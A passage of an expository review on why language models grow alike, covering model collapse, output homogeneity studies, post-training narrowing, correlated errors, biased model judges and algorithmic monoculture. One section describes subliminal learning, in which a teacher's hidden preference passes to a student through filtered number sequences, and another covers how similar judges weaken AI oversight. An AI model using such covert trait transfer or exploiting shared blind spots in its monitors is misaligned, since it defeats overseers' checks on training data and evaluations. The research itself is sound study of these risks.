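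The condition determines only whether collapse occurs over an unlimited number of generations, so it is of little use for predicting the next few. It also assumes that every arrow always supplies at least some fixed share of a model's training data and that all the models are trained to learn the same distribution. As with the theorems about single chains, a model that avoids collapse may still have a large error or lose rare cases.

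A closed loop is probably uncommon on the open web, because most developers keep collecting text that people wrote. It is easier to imagine in a specialised field. Wu and colleagues give the example of health records, where privacy rules make real data hard to obtain and developers may rely on synthetic records from a few existing models.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that distillation can pass on a teacher model's preferences through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before.

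The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and the student shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let the student start with the base model's parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have slightly different ones, $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For any set of prompts, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the change by $\Delta$:

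$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also shift the parameters that affect which animals the student prefers. If the student has a different base model, the same parameters have different functions and the argument no longer applies. Even with the same base model, the argument covers only small steps and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

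Later replications found the effect in some models but not others. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a favourite animal through its system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They had it generate 10,000 number sequences, discarded any that contained other text, and fine-tuned the student on the rest without that instruction. The student picked up some of the preferences when both models were Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma 3 also showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 did not.

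The result depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA correction. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

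The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. Asked about animals, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when they kept that prompt, but in less than 1% when they switched to Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with the usual prompt, most of the effect came from changes the LoRA correction made while the model was processing the word "Qwen". The students had apparently tied the teacher's preference to a cue that was present throughout their training.

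Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That fits their results with open models, but it may not explain all the results from Cloud's team, which found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud's team fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's method.

If the effect is as fragile as it looks in the open models, it probably does little to make models trained on ordinary web text alike. Such text comes from many models, most of which don't share the student's base, and it rarely includes the prompt that the student will later receive. The risk is greater when a company trains one of its models on data generated by another with the same base, and uses the same system prompt throughout.

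Checking the data for unwanted content would not help in that case, because the researchers had already removed everything except numbers. A 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes through the few tokens where the teacher's choice differs from what the student would have predicted. When they left those tokens out of the training, the effect disappeared. Omitting them may therefore be a safeguard, but they are also where a student has most to learn from its teacher, so in ordinary distillation this could remove much of the benefit.

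## How similar the outputs of different models are

Shared training data, base models and teacher models can all make models resemble one another. Researchers measure the resemblance by asking many finished models the same open-ended questions and comparing the answers. The answers overlap a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap would appear in any group answering the same question.

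### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers can measure how much a model repeats itself by asking it the same question many times, and how much different models agree by asking them all the same question. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself completely, but they never agree. If both models use each comparison half the time, two answers match half the time, whether they come from one model or both. So when answers from different models are less similar than repeated answers from one model, the models still differ somewhat.

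For answers longer than a word or two, most teams use embedding similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. If $z_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, the average for $n$ answers from one model is

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Fifty answers give 1,225 pairs. For two models with 50 answers each, the average similarity covers the 2,500 pairs with one answer from each model. The calculation takes little compute, but a high score can come from a shared topic, length or style as well as from a shared idea.

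The alternative is to label each answer with its main idea and count the labels. Studies often report the result as an effective number of ideas, $e^H$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. Two equally common ideas give exactly 2. But one idea with 86% of the answers and seven others with 2% each also give about 2, so the share of the most common idea should be reported as well.

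### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended questions. They took the questions from real conversations with GPT-4, and people checked that each one allowed many good answers. Each model answered every question 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

The detailed results cover 25 of the models. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Pairs of different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

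For each question, the team also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and reported two clusters, a large one of answers that compared time to a river and a smaller one of answers that compared it to a weaver. They called the whole pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thought more uniform in the long run. They suggested possible causes, including data pipelines that several developers share and contamination by synthetic data, but did not claim to know the cause.

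### What a re-analysis left standing

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these claims on two sets of answers. They collected new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Jiang's team gave them the original answers from 43 models.

They began with the two clusters. A two-dimensional map keeps only part of the information in an embedding, in their data 25% to 41% of the variance, so separate groups can merge on it. They therefore had a language model read 750 new metaphors and label what each one compared time to:

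| Time compared to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| A fire | 6.0% |
| Each of 32 other things | 4.1% or less |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors.)

Jiang's description of two clusters is wrong, but the answers are no more varied than it implied. The river accounted for 85.1% of answers with a single metaphor, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. In the original answers from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. Time is also an unusually favourable example for Jiang's claim, because it was among the least varied of twelve topics on most of the measures Schaeffer's team used to rank them by concentration.

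Their second objection concerns the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated questions even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this effect from pairs of original answers that responded to the same question with different ideas. They sorted the ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and many passed the 0.8 threshold:

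| Pairs of answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model (Jiang) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

(Jiang's figures here come from a test with min-p sampling, a decoding rule meant to increase variety.)

Some effect remains, because Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. As a rough estimate, if 20% to 32% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8, at least 43% to 52% of all the pairs must share an idea for 61% to do so overall. This assumes that different ideas from a single model are no more alike than different ideas from the whole pool, which may not be true. The estimate also covers only one model's repetition of itself. For different models, the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 start at about the level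 that Schaeffer's team found for different ideas.

It is also hard to interpret the finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models. If the 25 models were impossible to tell apart, 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 of them. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 answers would be expected to come from one model. Eight is between these two figures, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 varied human writers.

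The wording of Jiang's paper differs between versions. Schaeffer's team quote a version in which the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". In another version, Jiang's team describe two visually prominent regions on the map and say that the score for unrelated questions is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. The two teams therefore disagree less about the baseline than the dispute suggests.

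Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an Artificial Hivemind, though this doesn't show that there isn't one. The evidence mainly lacks a comparison with people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may simply reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

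### Counting one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked language models for single words, so that their answers could be compared without embeddings. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as to name a tree, and repeated each request eight times. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, ignoring spelling variants and plurals.

When the models were asked to name a tree, 95% of their answers were oak. Hammer made up 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers varied more in some other categories. Honesty, the most common virtue, made up 23% of answers, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. The one-word limit did not cause the agreement, since oak was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer freely.

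The leading answer in each category had an average share of 63%. Parikh calculated that this average would be 12% if models picked among the observed answers within each category in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text, so word frequency alone does not explain how often the models gave the same answer.

Parikh also compared the models with published records of what people name when given a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, and tended to leave out answers that people often give second, such as orange for a fruit. This is firmer evidence of agreement between models than an embedding score, because a shared style cannot make two different words match. But it covers only the choice of a single word, so it is weak evidence of how similar two essays or business plans would be.

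### A comparison with human answers

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier work by Wenger and Kenett that compared longer answers from models and people. They found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after they allowed for differences in the answers' structure.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They used OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers, and chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages that had at least three human replies. Then 23 models with openly available weights answered each prompt 50 times. These are the average similarities between two answers to the same prompt:

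| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The second row gives the fairest comparison between models and people, because the human answers to each prompt all come from different people and this row compares them with answers from different models. Fifty answers from one model are like fifty answers from one person, who would probably repeat themselves too. Using different models reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093, so more than half of the original gap came from sampling a single model repeatedly. Davey's team point out that the figure for a single model still matters in a society where millions of people consult the same one.

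The remaining gap of 0.093 is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.078 to 0.108. It appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the models were relatively weak and the human answers were more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models produced incoherent text outside English, which lowers their similarity without adding useful variety.

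It is less certain how comparable the human answers are with the models'. There were only about three human answers per prompt, which makes the human average noisy but should not bias it. Length is a bigger problem, because the models' answers were about four times as long and some of the Qwen models' answers included their reasoning. When Davey and colleagues cut the answers to their first 500 characters, the gap hardly changed, but they did this only for repeated answers from one model. They also confirmed that result with two other embedding models and a measure based on overlapping letter sequences, but they used only one embedding model to calculate the similarity between different models' answers.

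Shared style could therefore account for part of the 0.093 gap. Davey's and Schaeffer's teams used the same embedding model, and Schaeffer's team found that model answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, above the 0.657 for people and not far below the 0.750 for different models. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Labelling the ideas in Davey's human and model answers would show whether the models share ideas or mainly a way of writing.

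### Where the narrowing begins

A common explanation is post-training, especially training on human preferences. In an early result from 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that a model's output is less varied after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), this loss of variety appeared both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts.

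The mathematics of RLHF shows why this can happen. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

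Suppose a river metaphor and a thief metaphor start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the river 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, this slight preference makes the river $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the thief, which gives it 88% of their combined probability.

A reward model may score one answer above another even when people have no real preference between them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores followed human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on the scores would amplify these doubtful differences along with the real ones.

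In the two studies that compare successive stages of training most closely, however, much of the narrowing comes before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published its data and intermediate versions. They compared the base model with two post-trained lines, Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. They measured variety as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

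| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards kept 93%. Preference training had a clear effect on Instruct but little on Think, which had already lost most of its variety.

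Some of the loss of variety came from models making fewer mistakes. When the team compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming exercises and 83% on a test of following instructions. For stories, the effective number of distinct outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The variety of words generally stayed the same or rose while the variety of meaning fell. Guo's team found nearly the reverse in models retrained on their own text.

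Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in both Olmo 3 and another openly documented family, Tülu 3. They suspected that fine-tuning had only brought out habits already present in the base model. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five topics.

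They then added one more metaphor for each topic. When this was the comparison the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. The model did not adopt unlikely comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example. They tried repeating the example only for time, and the model adopted the unlikely comparison after five to seven copies.

Base models showed similar habits without any fine-tuning. Asked simply to complete "time is", they gave varied answers. When the prompt began in the manner of a helpful assistant, they settled on a few. These are the most common comparisons in 100 answers per topic:

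| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The most common comparison was the same in all three models for doubt and for language, but not for the other topics. A base model can therefore repeat itself without giving the same answers as other base models. Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common comparison sometimes changed between the base version of Llama 3.1 and its post-trained versions, so post-training may affect which answer is most common as well as how often it appears.

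Parikh's results connect post-training more directly with agreement between models. In three openly documented training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning moved a model's answers closer to those of other models than any other step did. He also measured how improbable each finished model's answers were among those of all the others, in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. Models from the large American developers averaged 1.54 bits, and models that small developers or hobbyists had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50. The models in these two groups also differ in size and training data, so the contrast alone doesn't show that post-training is responsible.

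### Whether AI-written training data is the cause

None of these studies isolates training on AI output as the cause of the similarity. Karouzos and colleagues come closest, because they know what data went into each stage of training. Two AI teachers wrote the reasoning examples for Think, while the examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Instruct lost less diversity at that stage. But both sets of examples relied heavily on AI-written text, and the developers built Instruct on the fine-tuned version of Think, so the comparison cannot show what human-written examples would have done.

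The habits that Fortier's team found in base models could also come from AI text. Recent web pages contain many chatbot answers, and a base model trained on them may imitate those answers when given a prompt in the style of an assistant. The team did not examine the pre-training data, but they suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to become repetitive because its data contained more text of this kind.

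Vu's experiment with models that train on each other's output lacked a matching comparison with real data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) does compare human and synthetic data for fine-tuning. In that study, fine-tuning reduced models' tendency to favour their own writing when they act as judges, most with human-written data and least with data from a single model. A similar design could test for homogenisation. Researchers could take several base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT, fine-tune one copy of each on human answers and another on AI answers to the same questions, and measure which set of copies ended up more alike.

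### Asking for more variety

Users and companies can try to get more varied answers from existing models. Jiang's team tested a decoding rule called min-p sampling and found that most answers remained similar. In the version of their paper that Schaeffer's team quote, they conclude that the solution has to come from training. Schaeffer's team reply that the failure of one decoding rule is not evidence about other methods, and that the human ratings collected by min-p's developers don't show that it increases variety.

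They tried changing the prompt instead, testing five prompts on 12 topics and 15 models. One prompt described the model as a poet known for startling images. Another instructed it to think of the metaphor most language models would choose and then pick a different one. All five prompts made the embeddings more spread out. With the poet prompt, an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the answers varied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Other researchers, including Zhang, Yu and colleagues in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), had already reported gains from prompting.

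The variety of ideas grew much less. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the team's language model could classify, but the share it could not classify doubled to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The team did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

Prompting made each model's own answers more varied but did not increase the average distance between different models' typical answers. Parikh's census suggests one reason is that models avoiding the most common answer mostly choose the same second one. For example, mustard makes up 91% of the condiments they name other than ketchup. If every user asked for a less obvious answer, many of them might therefore still get the same one.

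## Errors that different models share

People often use one model to check another, which works only if the models make different mistakes. Shared mistakes therefore matter more than shared metaphors, such as comparing time to a river, which do little harm.

Suppose that three models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user accepts the majority's answer. If the models err independently, the share of questions on which the majority is wrong is

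$$0.2^3 + 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.104$$

If three models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If the models are identical, voting changes nothing. In between, suppose a common cause leads all three models to the same answer on half the questions, and that answer is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors on the other half are independent, the majority is wrong on 15.2% of all questions.

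| Errors | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | All 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Common cause on half the questions | 15.2% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When the models' errors share a common cause, the error rate stays above 10% no matter how many models vote. The last column matters to users who treat disagreement between models as a warning, because they get no warning when all three models are wrong together.

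### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent real models are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard provided 349 models' answers to 12,032. For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out all other questions so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike merely because both are usually right.

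| Leaderboard | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33.3% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options, while most of those on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. Separately trained models would be unlikely to match this closely, so the two may have an undisclosed connection, or the data may contain an error.

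The team used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. Models of similar size also shared more errors. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often.

More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team allowed for these factors. In the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The figure for Hugging Face is 5 points. Choosing two of the best models from different companies may therefore be less of a check than it seems.

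The team found the same pattern outside multiple-choice tests. They had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and more accurate models did so more consistently.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

Another measure of similarity comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

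$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement. A model usually gives each option a probability, so the team calculates the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its probabilities. The expected agreement for questions with $m$ options is

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

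where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, if the models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, their expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. A value of zero means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. When two models choose different wrong answers, CAPA counts this as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts it as agreement because both are wrong.

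Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and rose more steeply among post-trained models. This supports Kim's result but is not fully independent of it, because both teams used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel's team fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller models that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were greater on tasks where the two models' predictions had been less similar before the training. If models' knowledge becomes more alike, developers may gain less from this kind of training.

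### Models as judges

Developers often have one model grade another's answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim's team tested a simple version of this, in which the judge's own multiple-choice answers serve as the answer key. An invented example shows what can go wrong. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the models it grades choose the same wrong answer as the judge in 60% of the cases where both are wrong:

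| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the graded model right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

The weaker model gains nine points for mistakes that the judge shares and loses five for correct answers to questions that the judge got wrong. The stronger model loses far more than it gains, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. Kim's team found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

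Goel's team also tested judges in a more realistic way, without using the judge's own answers as the answer key. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

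All nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers were more like their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and tended to be higher for the smaller judges. Excluding models from the judge's own company therefore doesn't remove the bias, because other companies' models can be similar to the judge too.

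The team did not show that similarity causes the higher marks. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its abilities, which nobody yet knows how to do. The controls also rely on multiple-choice accuracy, and some models may be better at free-text answers than their multiple-choice scores suggest.

### Shared errors in forecasts

Forecasting provides a different test because predictions can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already happened, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

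The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models probably knew hardly changed the average. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all three is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent forecasters. The standard formula gives slightly less, about 1.2:

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

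This conclusion is too strong, because two forecasters' errors on a question both depend on the same outcome. If two people independently pick probabilities at random, their forecasts average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, then each person's errors have a variance of $0.25 + 0.04$, of which 0.25 comes from the outcomes they share. The correlation between their errors is therefore $0.25/0.29$, or 0.86, higher than for any pair of models. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters in earlier research, whose errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if the questions and calculations were similar.

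There is better evidence that the models err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards those of the models. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and so had little reason to copy them.

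Some of the bias may have passed from people to models instead. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those Metaculus forecasters made before ChatGPT's release. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. With only five areas, the result could be chance ($p = 0.053$), and shared outcomes may have inflated this correlation too. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but that period had only 6 to 19 questions in each area.

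### Other reasons why models agree

Two models can give the same wrong answer without having influenced each other or learned from the same AI-written text. A question may be so hard that most models fail it, or it may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Models may also have learned a common human misconception from old books and web pages. A vote among the models would not correct these errors, but the errors don't show that AI-written training data made the models alike.

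Mislabelled questions are different, because the models may be right and the answer key wrong. This alone can make accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose that 4% of four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key. Two equally good models make their real mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options:

| Each model's true accuracy | Agreement when the key marks both wrong |
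|---|---|
| 70% | 41% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 98% | 97% |

With a perfect answer key, agreement would be 33% in every row. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so a growing share of their supposed errors are correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty key, and the models agree on those answers. An ambiguous question has a similar effect if good models all choose the most natural reading and the key is based on another. Faults in the tests could therefore explain part of the trend that Kim's and Goel's teams found.

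Neither team appears to have measured how large that part is. Goel's team found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason for the trend. But this check was preliminary and did not separate faulty questions from hard ones.

CAPA's expected agreement also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, two models that get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones have an average accuracy of 80%. Even if they err independently on the hard questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.15 instead of zero.

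### A baseline for each question

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, removed one of these explanations, that some wrong answers are tempting. They had 38 models, including some from 2026, answer questions from ten sets of tests, with each model answering every question five times. For each pair of models, they compared all the answers to the same question and calculated how often, when at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer.

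To find out how much agreement to expect, they looked at the other 36 models. If those models nearly all choose the same wrong answer to a question, it says little about a particular pair that they choose it too. For each question, Tieman and Markou calculated the chance that two wrong answers from the other models match, then averaged these chances to get $\bar h$. If the pair's error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected share is

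$$E = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}\,\bar h$$

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and $\bar h$ is 0.6, then $E$ is 0.067. The final score is $(\text{observed share} - E)/(1 - E)$, which has the same form as CAPA. In this example, an observed share of 0.16 gives a score of 0.10.

Some excess agreement remained. When Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs by how similarly the models write, the average score was about 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Tempting wrong answers therefore don't seem to explain all of the shared errors.

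Shared difficulty might explain the rest, because the formula uses each model's error rate over all questions. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time overall, but make all their mistakes on the harder half of the questions, where they err independently 40% of the time. With $\bar h$ at 0.6, they would score about 0.09, as high as the average for the least similar pairs. More uneven difficulty would raise the score further. A stricter baseline would also estimate the chance of an error separately for each question.

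Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to predict which models share errors from the way they write. They took pairs of answers to the open-ended questions from Jiang's study and compressed them with a standard algorithm. Two answers share patterns if they take much less space compressed together than separately. After the researchers adjusted for how often each character occurs, models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors. This held on all ten sets of tests, but the average correlation was only −0.22, after controls for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. Before the adjustment, and with controls for accuracy alone, the relationship was slightly reversed, so the result depends on how they corrected the measure.

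In an analysis that controlled for accuracy, embedding similarity did not clearly predict shared errors. Two models that write similar stories or metaphors do not necessarily make the same mistakes.

### When employers share a ranking

The reason several systems share an error may matter little to the people affected by their decisions. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The usual worry is that one unexpected fault will affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens.

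In the basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent evaluator, the second firm would have had a chance to spot a good candidate the algorithm had missed.

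We can calculate an example with three candidates who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. It uses one of the paper's ranking models, the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.17 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. These are a firm's expected gains:

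| | Other firm uses an evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each gains 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would have gained if both had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model this can happen for any candidate values and any level of evaluator accuracy, if the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators by the right amount.

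The loss in this example is only about half a per cent, but it is about 4% in one of their own examples, which uses a different ranking model. They can also construct cases in which the firms' combined gain turns negative. But under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking does no harm. With some kinds of ranking error, a firm does better using the same ranking as its competitor than using an equally accurate independent one.

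### Applicants whom every system rejects
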